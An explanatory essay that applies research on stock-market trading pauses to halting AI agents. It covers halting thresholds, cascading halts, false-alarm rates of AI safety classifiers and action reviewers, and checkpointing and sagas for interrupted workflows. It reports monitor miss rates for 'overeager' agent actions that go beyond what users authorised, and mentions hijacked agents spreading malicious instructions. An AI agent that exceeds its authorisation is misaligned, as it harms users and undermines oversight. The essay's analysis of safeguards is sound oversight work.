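The two groups also differed before the pauses began. Spreads in the paused stocks were already about 10% wider than in the comparison group 45 minutes before the pause, and volatility was higher for the last half hour. Hautsch and Horvath attribute this to traders expecting a pause, but pauses depended on a stock's price over the previous five minutes, so hardly anyone could have seen one coming 45 minutes ahead. Some of the paused stocks were probably already trading in worse conditions that day. Pauses plausibly add volatility, but the reported doubling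 is likely an overestimate.

### A natural experiment in Tokyo

The strongest recent study, Kasahara and Yamada's *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. It uses a quirk in the rules of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which sets its pause limits in yen and raises them sharply when a stock's price crosses certain levels. A stock that closed at ¥990 pauses at the next morning's open if its price would move more than ¥15, or 1.5%. A stock that closed at ¥1,000 has a limit of ¥30, or 3%. An overnight fall of 2% therefore pauses the first stock and not the second, although the ten-yen difference in their closing prices is a very weak guide to how turbulent either stock will be.

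The data cover the 500 most valuable listed firms from January 2014 to March 2021, with 77,528 pauses at the morning open, or about one for every eleven stock-days. The researchers compared each firm with itself on other days and with other firms on the same day. When the limit was one percentage point further away, a pause was 8.3 percentage points less likely, and the logarithm of volatility in the first half hour of trading was 0.031 higher. If the distance to the limit affects volatility only by making pauses more or less likely, the effect of one pause is:

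change in log volatility = 0.031 ÷ (−0.083) ≈ −0.37

A pause reduced volatility by about 31%. It also narrowed spreads, which averaged 0.17% of the share price, by about 0.08 percentage points. The effect on volatility was strongest immediately after trading began and had shrunk by more than two-thirds after 90 minutes.

A simple comparison in the same data would misleadingly suggest that pauses make markets more volatile. Stocks that paused were about 17% more volatile afterwards than stocks that did not, even after the researchers allowed for size, turnover and the previous day's volatility.

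The calculation fails if a stock's price level affects its volatility in some other way. The minimum price step could be one such way, because a one-yen step matters more for a cheap stock. Kasahara and Yamada allowed for this and found almost the same effect. The result also held for the 100 largest and most liquid companies alone.

### Why the two results differ

The Nasdaq and Tokyo studies differ in their methods, but they also examine different kinds of pause:

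| | Nasdaq, 2010–2014 | Tokyo, 2014–2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the pause comes | During trading | Before the day's first trade |
| Price move needed | Usually 5–10% within minutes | Usually 1.5–3% since the previous close |
| Length | Five minutes | Until orders match within the limits, typically three minutes |
| Comparison | Similar moves before pauses existed | Stocks with nearer and more distant limits |

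A Tokyo pause at the open briefly delays an auction that was about to happen. It doesn't interrupt anyone who is already trading, and it ends as soon as enough orders arrive on the other side. The 31% figure also applies only to borderline cases, where a slightly different limit would have changed whether the stock paused, so it gives little guidance on a stock that has just fallen 20%.

Tokyo's pauses worked less well when the whole market moved sharply. On the 10% of days with the largest overnight market moves, the estimates imply that a pause reduced volatility by about 16%, compared with 39% on other days. Pauses also helped less after a stock had fallen overnight (24%) than after it had risen (37%). Kasahara and Yamada suggest that people who usually buy falling stocks are more reluctant to do so when the whole market is falling. If so, pauses were likely to be less effective than usual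 on 24 August 2015.

Both studies offer little evidence about the repeated pauses of that morning. The Nasdaq sample excludes pauses that came within two hours of another one, and the Tokyo sample excludes stocks that paused again within half an hour of reopening. These exclusions make each pause easier to measure, but they leave out repeated pauses, the pattern that did the most damage in 2015.

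Both studies also measure only the stock that paused. Moise and Flaherty summarise earlier research by Jiang, McInish and Upson that linked a halt in one security to wider spreads in related ones. A pause could therefore calm one stock while making others harder to trade, and still appear successful in a study of the paused stock alone.

### Prices that came back after a pause

Another approach is to look at where the price goes after a pause. If the stock keeps falling, the fall probably reflected news, but if it bounces back, the cause was more likely a brief shortage of buyers. Moise and Flaherty compared the price before a stock's first pause of the day with its price within a minute of the last reopening, and checked whether the later price was back inside the old band.

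For Tier 1 securities, prices returned inside the band after 83% of pauses in the summer of 2013 and 87% in the summer of 2014, but those figures come from only seven and 16 pauses. Tier 2 securities had 2,279 pauses in the second period. Prices returned after 46% of them and moved further away after 1%. The economists set aside the other 53%, which were in securities with less than $1,000 of trading in the minute before the pause. Prices therefore returned after nearly all of the Tier 2 pauses they counted.

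However, a price can count as having come back after recovering very little of its fall. Suppose a stock with a reference price of $25.00 and a 5% band pauses at $23.75 and reopens at $23.80. This counts as a reversal because the price is inside the band again, even though it has recovered only five cents of a $1.25 fall.

Even when a price recovered fully, the pause may have worked by giving buyers time to arrive, or it may only have delayed buyers who would have come within seconds anyway. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no comparison group of similar moves without a pause. It does show that few of these pauses did what the SEC intended, which was to let the market adjust to a large and lasting change in value.

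### What pauses do well

In theory, pauses can help because buyers and sellers don't all arrive at once. In continuous trading, an urgent seller takes whatever bids are there. A pause collects orders over several minutes, so the seller can meet buyers who needed time to notice the fall and decide what the stock was worth. Lawrence Harris, a finance professor, argued in the 1990s that pauses help when uninformed traders are driving the price but do harm when informed traders are, because the price then stays wrong for longer.

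Orders gathered in this way before Toyota's opening on 13 March 2020. The stock had closed at ¥6,309 the day before. At 9 a.m. the waiting orders would have matched at ¥5,850, a fall of 7.3%, so the exchange paused the stock. New orders raised the matching price, and Toyota opened nine minutes later at ¥5,926, down 6.1%. Sellers at the open received ¥76 more per share than they would have at 9 a.m.

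Across all the Tokyo pauses, about 14% of the initial move had reversed by the time trading began. Most of the pressure to reverse came from new orders placed against the move, often at prices competitive enough to change the price at which orders would match. However, Kasahara and Yamada found no measurable difference in how well the opening price predicted that day's close. Their evidence that pauses lead to calmer trading is stronger than their evidence that pauses make the opening price more accurate.

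Hautsch and Horvath found that pauses on Nasdaq helped reveal a stock's eventual price sooner, but only after rises. When a stock jumped and trading continued, its price stayed too low for three to four minutes. One minute after the jump, it typically still had to rise by about another 9% of the initial jump. When a pause followed the jump, the waiting orders indicated the eventual price within a minute. After falls, prices settled about as quickly without a pause. Hautsch and Horvath excluded 37 of their 195 pauses because the stock did not reach a stable price within an hour.

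Hautsch and Horvath suggested that pauses could be shorter than five minutes, since the waiting orders settled quickly. Christie and colleagues found smoother reopenings after long halts, but those halts followed company announcements that people had to read and interpret, which takes longer than resolving a sudden shortage of orders.

Pauses and price bands can also prevent trades at absurd prices. Moise and Flaherty used cancelled trades as a rough measure of these:

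| Period | Cancelled trades a day, Tier 1 | Cancelled trades a day, Tier 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to 5 May 2010, no breakers | 278 | 195 |
| December 2012 to April 2013, single-stock breakers | 152 | 110 |
| May to August 2014, full LULD | 160 | 120 |

Exchanges cancelled far fewer trades once they had some kind of breaker, but LULD brought no further drop. The earlier decline may have other causes, because in September 2010 the exchanges also changed their rules on which trades to cancel. In a 2016 study of the single-stock breakers, Brogaard and Roshak found that after the breakers began, there were fewer extreme price moves, but prices adjusted more slowly to real changes in value. That trade-off is good for an investor with a market order in a stock that is about to trade at one cent.

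### The rush to trade before a halt

A halt can also affect a market before it begins. If traders expect one soon, those who need to sell may do so immediately, and their selling can cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect because the price seems to be drawn towards the level that triggers a halt.

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Large investors normally split an order into parts, because selling everything at once pushes the price down further. A possible halt makes waiting riskier. The choice can be put in a simplified form:

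sell now if (chance of a halt before the next sale) × (cost of being unable to sell) > extra cost of selling at once

Suppose an investor would lose 3% if a halt kept them from selling, and rushing to sell before it costs an extra 0.5%. Rushing makes sense once the chance of a halt exceeds one in six. Suppose also that the price is 1.5% above the level that triggers a halt. Selling in two parts would lower the price by 1% each time, but trading would continue because buyers would have time to return in between. Selling everything at once would lower it by 2% and cause a halt. Other investors who see the price approaching the trigger face the same choice, so each rushed sale raises the chance of a halt for the rest.

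In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing show that a magnet effect can arise even if nobody has a large order to split. Their model has optimistic investors, who borrow to buy shares, and pessimistic ones. A halt is dangerous for the optimists because bad news may arrive while they can't sell, so they have to sell shares to pay off their loans before trading stops. The pessimists have to buy those shares, so the price at the halt is whatever they will pay.

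Suppose a market-wide breaker trips at 93. Pessimists think the market is worth 97, but there are many optimists, so the price is 99.5. Bad news then lowers everyone's estimate by 4. Without a breaker, the price would also fall by about 4, to 95.5. With one, it can fall by 6.5, to the pessimists' new estimate of 93, and trading stops. In the model, a breaker therefore lowers prices, increases volatility and makes a halt more likely. The model's halt lasts for the rest of the day, so the result fits a long closure better than a five-minute pause.

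Experiments and market data give some support for the magnet effect, in which people rush to trade before a possible halt. In a laboratory market run by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001), people traded faster when a halt was possible, but prices were no less accurate. Moise and Flaherty also describe a study by Goldstein and Kavajecz of the US market-wide halt in October 1997, which found that trading sped up as the halt became more likely. Kasahara and Yamada found no magnet effect at Tokyo's morning open, but there is less reason to expect one there because nobody can trade ahead of the first auction.

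Buyers can respond to a possible halt too, by staying away, as some market makers did on 24 August 2015.

### China's four-day breaker

The clearest real case is China's market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day.

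On Monday 4 January, the breaker's first trading day, the index took more than two hours of trading to fall 5%. After the 15-minute halt, its loss reached 7% in only about six minutes, and the market closed for the day. On Thursday 7 January, the index fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of the open and its loss reached 7% within about two minutes of reopening, so the whole day's trading lasted about 15 minutes. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission withdrew the breaker, acknowledging that it had a certain magnet effect and that its harms outweighed its benefits.

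The two thresholds gave investors a strong reason to rush to sell. Once trading resumed with the market down 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent anyone from selling until the next day. In terms of the rule above, both the chance of a halt and the cost of being caught in one were high. Draus and van Achter, whose work Moise and Flaherty cite, blamed badly chosen triggers for this kind of rush.

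The selling also had other causes. China's currency was falling that week, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. The market kept falling without the breaker: the main Shanghai index lost more than 5% on 11 January and more than 6% on 26 January. The speed of the falls after each reopening is better evidence for a magnet effect, although panics often accelerate without a breaker.

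### The US halts of March 2020

The US market-wide breaker had a much milder record in the COVID-19 sell-off. It stopped trading for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%. The index did not reach the second threshold of 13% on any of those days, though it came within about a percentage point on 16 March.

In 2021 a working group of exchanges and other market participants reported to the SEC that the four halts of March 2020 appeared to have calmed volatility without causing harm. It recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute length. But the exchanges were assessing a system they run themselves, and all four halts came during ten days of extreme news, so nobody can know how those days would have gone without them. The halts did not end the selling. On the first three days the index closed 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0% down, below the level at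 which trading had stopped. On the fourth, 18 March, it closed above that level, 5.2% down.

The US design probably explains much of the contrast with China. After the first US halt, the index had to fall another six percentage points to cause a second, which would also have lasted only 15 minutes. Only a 20% fall would have closed the market for the day, so investors who waited were unlikely to be locked in for long. The evidence against a magnet effect is thin, because three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the open, which left little time for a rush to sell. Only the halt of 18 March, shortly before 1 p.m., followed hours of trading.

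A single LULD pause should create even less of a rush than these halts, since it is short and affects only one security. But by the third or fourth pause in a fund such as RSP on 24 August 2015, anyone who needed to sell could reasonably expect another pause almost at once, so they had a strong reason to take whatever price was available while the fund was open.

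## How to weigh the cost of a false halt against the harm a halt prevents

Research on trading pauses estimates how a pause affects a market that is already disturbed. Anyone setting a safeguard also has to estimate how likely the disturbance is to be real and what the halt will cost if it isn't. A short rule combines these quantities, and it applies to halting an AI agent as well as a security.

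### The halting threshold

Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices starts sending unusually large payments. Someone may have hijacked it, or it may just be the end of the quarter. Call the probability of a real disturbance p and the loss from letting it run L. A halt prevents a share e of that loss, and it costs C in delay and repair whether or not the disturbance is real. Halting pays when the expected saving is larger than the cost:

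p × e × L > C, or p > C ÷ (e × L)

Suppose a halt costs $10,000 and an unchecked hijacking would cost $1 million. If half the money is usually gone before a halt takes effect, e is 0.5 and the threshold is $10,000 ÷ $500,000, or 2%.

An operator who halts agents when the chance of harm is exactly 2% will be wrong 49 times out of 50 and still break even, because fifty halts cost $500,000 and the one justified halt saves $500,000. A high proportion of false halts therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard is too sensitive.

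The threshold depends as much on e as on L. If a halt prevents only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 10%. If halts make disturbances worse, e is negative and a halt is not justified at any probability. The Nasdaq and Tokyo studies of trading pauses imply different answers on whether e is above zero, at least if volatility is a fair measure of the loss.

### When one halt causes others

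A halted agent may leave other agents waiting for its output, and some of them may then trip safeguards of their own. If each halt causes m further halts on average, those cause m² more, and so on. As long as m is below 1, the total is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

If every halt costs the same, the total cost and the threshold both rise by this factor:

| Further halts caused by each halt (m) | Total halts | Threshold |
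| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100% |

When m is 0.98, a halt breaks even only if the disturbance is certain, and above that it always loses money. At 1 or more the sum has no finite value, though on a real platform the cascade would end when someone intervened or no agents were left to halt. Small errors in estimating m also matter more as it approaches 1. An operator who believes m is 0.90 when it is 0.95 will underestimate the cost by half.

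The pauses of 24 August 2015 give a rough idea of how large m can get. The 327 ETPs that paused did so 1,058 times, an average of 3.2 times each. If each fund's first pause set off all its later ones, m was about 0.69. The true value for repeat pauses in the same fund was probably lower, because prices were moving violently and some funds would have paused again anyway. But this estimate leaves out pauses that spread from one security to another through the pricing loop.

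The formula also assumes that the further halts prevent no harm. That is wrong when the disturbance itself is spreading, for example when hijacked agents are passing malicious instructions to others. The operator may then want the others to halt.

### Rare disturbances and frequent checks

Even a very accurate safeguard produces mostly false halts if real disturbances are rare enough. Suppose a platform runs 100,000 agents and checks each one every minute, which makes 144 million checks a day. With one false alarm per million checks, it has 144 false halts a day. If ten real disturbances also occur and the safeguard catches nine:

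share of halts that are justified = 9 ÷ (9 + 144) ≈ 6%

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection systems, which watch computers for break-ins. Under assumptions that Axelsson considered reasonable, the false-alarm rate was the limiting factor, and it had to be around 1 in 100,000 before an alarm was good evidence of a break-in. The imaginary platform's rate is ten times lower, but 94% of its halts are still false because it makes over 14 million checks for every real disturbance. For half of its halts to be justified, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 16 million.

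Whether 6% is good enough depends on the threshold. At $10,000 each, the day's 153 halts cost $1.53 million and the nine justified ones save $4.5 million, so the safeguard is well worth having. But if m is 0.8, the same halts cost $7.65 million, and the platform would be better off without it. The safeguard breaks even when m is about 0.66.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same difficulty, that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" in response. Waiting for a second alarm can help a great deal if the two alarms err for unrelated reasons. Two independent checks that each err once in a million would err together once in a trillion. But a bad baseline, such as the $30 reference price for a $20 fund, will trip the second check as easily as the first.

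### Separate errors and shared faults

Errors that occur together also change what false halts do to a workflow. Suppose a workflow uses 20 agents, it needs all of them, and each has a 1% chance of a false halt during the job. If the halts are independent:

chance of an interruption = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If one shared fault halts all 20 agents or none, each agent still has a 1% chance of a halt, but the workflow stops only 1% of the time. The workflow stops less often than it would with independent halts, but no agent is left to take over when it does. With independent halts, about nine interruptions in ten involve a single agent.

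The difference is larger across a platform. With 5,000 such workflows, independent halts interrupt about 910 every time, which an operator can plan for. A fault shared by the whole platform interrupts none of them 99 times out of 100 and all 5,000 the other time. The average falls to 50, but when the shared fault does cause a halt, it interrupts more than five times as many workflows as independent halts usually do. Staff who can restart 900 workflows may be overwhelmed by 5,000, much as market makers in 2015 had too few people to restart their pricing systems after so many pauses.

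Shared faults are a realistic worry because agents on a platform usually pass through the same checks. *Parallax* (2026) describes a test of one screening system on 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending email. The strictest setting blocked 18 of them. Fourteen of those blocks came from a single classifier trained to recognise malicious text, which labelled ordinary file, email and web actions as attacks with complete confidence. A more lenient setting, which sent the error-prone types of action to a different check, blocked none of the 50. With a sample that small, the true rate of wrongful blocks under the lenient setting could still be as high as about 6%.

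An update can introduce a shared fault too. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, retrained a classifier to block a reported way around the safeguards on its model Fable 5. The new version also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### How the assumed rates compare with published ones

One false alarm per million checks is far lower than any false-alarm rate AI laboratories have reported. Some of the reported figures are for safety classifiers, which screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use.

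Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer for actions outside its sandbox, the restricted area where the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions it examined, and that 99.93% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox, went ahead.

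| Safeguard | What the rate counts | Rate | Per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary platform | False halts per check | 0.0001% | 1 |
| First Constitutional Classifiers | Additional refusals of harmless queries | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Next-generation classifiers | Refusals of harmless queries | 0.05% | 500 |
| Claude Code auto mode | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| Codex Auto-review | All actions denied, rightly or wrongly | 0.07% | 700 |

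The published rates are 500 to 4,000 times the assumed one. If 100,000 agents each took one action a minute and a check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, it would produce 576,000 false blocks a day. An agent would have a one-in-three chance of at least one false block in 100 actions.

Auto mode halts an agent only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Until then, it gives the agent the reason for each block and lets it look for a safer approach. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million actions, or nine times a day on the imaginary platform. But they may not be independent, because an agent whose action was blocked may still need to do much the same thing. If each false block makes the next one 50% likely, three in a row would occur once in 1,000 actions, or 144,000 times a day.

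Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex finds an acceptable way to continue more than half the time when its actions are denied. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer examined 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. That is still 300 stops per million actions, although some may have been justified.

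### Fewer false blocks, more missed dangers

Auto mode's low false-positive rate comes with more missed "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. Auto mode uses a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the slower check cuts false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

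The halting threshold shows when that exchange is worth making. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is truly dangerous, so 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones:

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter alone | 93 | 8,492 | 1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The second stage releases about 8,100 actions, of which ten are dangerous, or roughly one in 800. Releasing them is right if a false block does more than an 800th of the harm that a justified block prevents. At the 2% threshold, releasing them is clearly right. But a false block in auto mode usually leads to one retry. If a retry costs $1, releasing the actions makes sense only if the ten dangerous ones would each do less than about $800 of damage. Many overeager actions would probably do less than that, but deleting a production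 database would do more. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

These rates also depend heavily on the cases in the test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false positives on 1.50% of questions in one chemistry test and 26.05% in a harder one. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode whose tasks deliberately put permitted and forbidden actions side by side. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of the permitted actions and missed 81% of the forbidden ones. Even so, 27 of its 49 blocks were justified, a much larger share than in the example above, because more than half of the actions in the test were forbidden.

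An average over all users can hide such differences. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. When they were, the system usually passed the request to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a set of test tasks. Rates per session are also hard to compare with rates per action. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions included a denial, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If sessions averaged about 26 actions, wrongly blocking 0.4% of actions would be enough to produce a denial in about 10% of sessions.

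### Losses with no clear limit

The threshold becomes hard to use when nobody can set an upper bound on L. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that someone could use the model to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew this would block many harmless requests and accepted it because misuse could be catastrophic. If a fallback costs a user $1 and would prevent half of a $1 billion loss, it is worthwhile even if as few as one request in 500 million is dangerous.

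That reasoning supports a very cautious setting, but it sets no limit on caution. As L grows without bound, the threshold falls to zero, and an operator following the rule would halt everything on the faintest suspicion. The operator has to settle on a finite estimate of L and include in C the useful work that the halts prevent, such as research into treatments.

The risk of irreversible loss is a further reason to halt early. An operator can lift a halt after an hour but can't recall a leaked secret, so halting lets people investigate before deciding whether to continue. The argument is weaker when the halt itself causes permanent harm, as it did to investors who needed to sell during a pause.

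A better classifier can reduce false halts even when the threshold stays low, because it separates harmless requests from dangerous ones more precisely. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic later gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Published false-positive rates for these models therefore include both real mistakes and requests that the company chose to block even though it knew they were probably harmless.

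### Uncertain odds and misplaced costs

The probability p is often the least certain number in the calculation. Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no cases at all. The operator can still decide if the whole plausible range lies on one side of the threshold. If p is between 0.1% and 1% and the threshold is 2%, the agent should keep running. If the range is 0.1% to 10%, the operator needs better evidence to apply the rule.

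The rule also adds up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them. The burden of Fable 5's early safeguards fell mostly on people doing legitimate biology, while the protection was for everyone. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company also charges for certain requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including those stopped by the biology classifier, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

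An operator that considers only its own costs will set the threshold too low or too high. If it bears a tenth of C and its users bear the rest, its threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%, and it will halt many agents that should keep running. If it bears all of C but only a tenth of L, its threshold rises to 20%, and it will let agents run when the people they could harm would want them stopped.

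## What a halted agent leaves unfinished: broken workflows and stranded transactions

The halting threshold uses a single figure for the cost of a false halt, but that cost depends on what the agent was doing and how long it stays stopped. A trading pause blocks new trades without affecting completed ones, whereas a halt can stop an agent between two steps that are useful only together. The agent is then much like a market maker in August 2015 that had bought a fund but couldn't sell the fund's underlying shares.

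### An interrupted trip

Suppose an agent is arranging a work trip that starts in three weeks. At 10:00 it pays $600 for a flight that is fully refundable for 24 hours and nonrefundable after that. It also puts a 30-minute hold on a hotel room. At 10:10, while the agent is filling in an online form for a visa appointment, a fraud detector wrongly flags the quick run of bookings as a hijacking, and the platform stops the agent.

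| Length of halt | Flight | Hotel | Visa appointment | Likely loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | Paid, still refundable | 15 minutes left on the hold | Form still open | A few minutes |
| 1 hour | Paid, still refundable | Hold ended 40 minutes ago; a similar room costs $80 more | Login and half-finished form gone | $80 and some repeated work |
| 1 day | No longer refundable | Few rooms left | No appointments left before departure | $600, because the traveller can't go |

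The loss grows in jumps as deadlines pass. Suppose the platform lifts half of its false halts within five minutes, 40% after an hour and 10% after a day. The average loss is then:

0.4 × $80 + 0.1 × $600 = $92

The one halt in ten that lasts a day accounts for almost two-thirds of that, so slow reviews can matter as much as frequent false alarms. A long halt is more likely to go unnoticed because a traveller who finds the airline's receipt in the mailbox may assume that the agent has arranged everything.

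### What goes wrong while an agent is stopped

An agent's working state is everything it needs for the next step, such as the user's instructions, the results of earlier searches, its plan and the reference numbers it has collected. Some of this may exist only in the memory of the program that runs the agent. If the platform halts the agent by shutting down that program, the agent restarts without that information. It may find the flight receipt in the traveller's mailbox, but it will have no record of the three hotels it had ruled out.

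Logins also expire, and a restart can end them early. Railway's *Dashboard and API unavailable, builds paused* (2026) reports that the hosting company cancelled some logins while repairing an outage on 21 October, so those users had to sign in again. An agent working through a user's login often can't sign in again by itself, because the website sends a code to the user's phone. The agent then stays stopped until the user responds, even if the platform has lifted the halt.

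Some of the agents left waiting may belong to other organisations. A taxi firm's agent may need the flight number, and an agent at the traveller's employer may need the hotel price before it can approve the budget. If either stops waiting, the platform can't restart it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues noted in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that failures between agents of different organisations can be beyond any one organisation's controls.

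Lifting a halt can also cause trouble, because thousands of agents may contact the same services at once. Suppose 10,000 agents each send a request to a booking service that can answer 500 a second. In the first second, 9,500 requests fail. If every unsuccessful agent tries again each second, the service needs 20 seconds to answer them all and receives 105,000 requests in that time. It may take much longer, since an overloaded service often answers fewer requests than usual. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to a minute before its first request, about 167 requests arrive per second, which the service can handle.

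Operators sometimes restart in stages, which limits the load but leaves some users waiting. After a power failure in London in October 2026, Google Cloud gave priority to work that was already running, and customers could not necessarily start new work, according to its report *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026). During a separate outage, Railway planned to restore software builds for Enterprise customers first and free users last. Thirteen hours after its first notice, it was still preparing the first stage.

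### Checkpoints and durable execution

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's working state. With durable execution, the platform saves the result of every step as it finishes. After a stop, it reads back the saved results and continues from the first step that has none. For the trip, the saved record might look like this:

1. Flight: paid, with the airline's booking reference.
2. Hotel: room held until 10:30, with the hotel's reference.
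3. Visa appointment: started, no result.

The agent can resume at the third step without searching for flights again. The software described in *AgentSPEX* (2026) similarly records the model's responses, tool results and the conversation state at each step, and it can resume from any checkpoint.

*Beyond Autonomy* (2026) presents a strict design for agents that stop to wait for human approval. A stopped task resumes only from its checkpoint, and nothing held in memory survives a restart. This makes the restart predictable, but the agent loses anything the designers left out of the checkpoint.

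The checkpoints from which a halted agent resumes may leave out a lot. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) surveys 12 checkpoint systems for agents. Checkpoints in widely used frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI save the conversation, the agent's memory, finished tasks and pending steps, but not the files and running programs that the agent is using. If an agent is halted while filling in a visa form on a temporary server, it may resume with a record of its work on the form but not the form itself.

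A checkpoint cannot restore anything outside the platform. For example, an agent's saved record may still list a hotel hold at 11:10, although the hotel released the room at 10:30. If the agent relies on that record, it may tell the traveller that the room is secure. The agent needs to check every saved result that could have changed during the halt, and a longer halt means more results to check.

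The operator also has to choose which checkpoint to use. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the latest checkpoint from the latest one the system marked as fit for recovery. It sets out a test that compares the two after three kinds of failure: an error in a step, an agent that repeats the same action, and an agent that keeps working without making progress.

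Restarting an agent from an older checkpoint is usually safer after a justified halt, because a hijacked agent's latest state may contain the attacker's instructions. But if the halt was false, the latest state is sound and going back further discards good work. An operator that restarts agents before finding out whether the alarm was false has to guess which checkpoint to use.

### How to avoid paying twice

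A halt is especially risky when it comes between an action and the record of it. Suppose the airline takes the $600, but the platform stops the agent before it can save the airline's reply. The latest checkpoint lists the payment as unfinished, so the agent pays again when it resumes.

A request identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key, can prevent this. The agent's software creates a unique code, saves it, and then sends it with the payment. The airline keeps a list of the codes it has processed. If the same code arrives twice, the airline sends back the original result without charging the card again. The software has to save the code first, because a halt between sending the payment and saving the code could leave the agent unable to retry safely.

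This protection is weaker for AI agents than for ordinary programs. An ordinary program repeats exactly the same request, but a language model may make a new plan after a restart and choose a different flight. The airline treats that as a new purchase with a new code, so the traveller pays for two flights. The protection can also expire during a long halt. If the airline deletes codes after 24 hours, a retry after that goes through as a second payment.

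### All steps or none

Atomicity means either all the steps of a transaction take effect or none do. The trip would be atomic if the traveller ended up with a flight, a room and a visa appointment, or with none of them and no charges. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to a whole agent task. The task becomes final only if it meets its conditions, and otherwise the system reverses or offsets whatever the agent has done.

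Databases often achieve atomicity across several computers with two-phase commit. In the first phase, a coordinator checks whether every participant can complete its part. Each participant that confirms it can reserves what it needs and must then follow the coordinator's decision. In the second phase, the coordinator instructs all participants to go ahead if every one confirmed, and otherwise to cancel.

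Suppose the travel agent is the coordinator, and the airline, the hotel and the consulate have all said yes. A false alarm stops the agent before its decision reaches the hotel. The hotel doesn't know whether the decision is to go ahead or cancel, so it can't charge for the room or sell it to anyone else. It has to keep the room empty until the agent restarts or someone settles the matter by hand. If the platform halts 1,000 such agents, it can tie up 1,000 rooms and as many aircraft seats.

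Two-phase commit suits transactions that finish in moments better than tasks that take hours. Long transactions can severely slow other work or force a chain of cancellations, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues note in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026). Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues point out in *Atomix* (2026) that most of the services an agent uses don't offer two-phase commit. A hotel that holds a room for only 30 minutes avoids the problem of long transactions because it can release the room without asking anyone, but the traveller may then have a flight and no room.

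### Sagas and compensating actions

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser arrangement in *Sagas* (1987). A saga splits a long transaction into steps that each become final on their own, and pairs every step with a compensating action that offsets it. If the saga fails after step j, the system carries out the compensating actions in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Here T is a step and C is its compensating action. Nobody has to wait for a coordinator, but other people can see the finished steps before the system offsets them, and offsetting a step doesn't always return things to how they were:

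| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for the flight | Cancel it and request a refund | Nothing within 24 hours, a $600 loss after that |
| Hold the hotel room | Release the hold | Nothing |
| Book a visa appointment | Cancel it | Someone else may take the slot |
| Email the arrival time to the hosts | Send a correction | The hosts may have acted on the first message |

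A halted agent can't carry out these actions itself, so another program must be able to. *SagaLLM* (2025), which applies sagas to groups of AI agents, saves each step's inputs, outputs and context. The system can then offset a step even if the agent that took it is no longer available.

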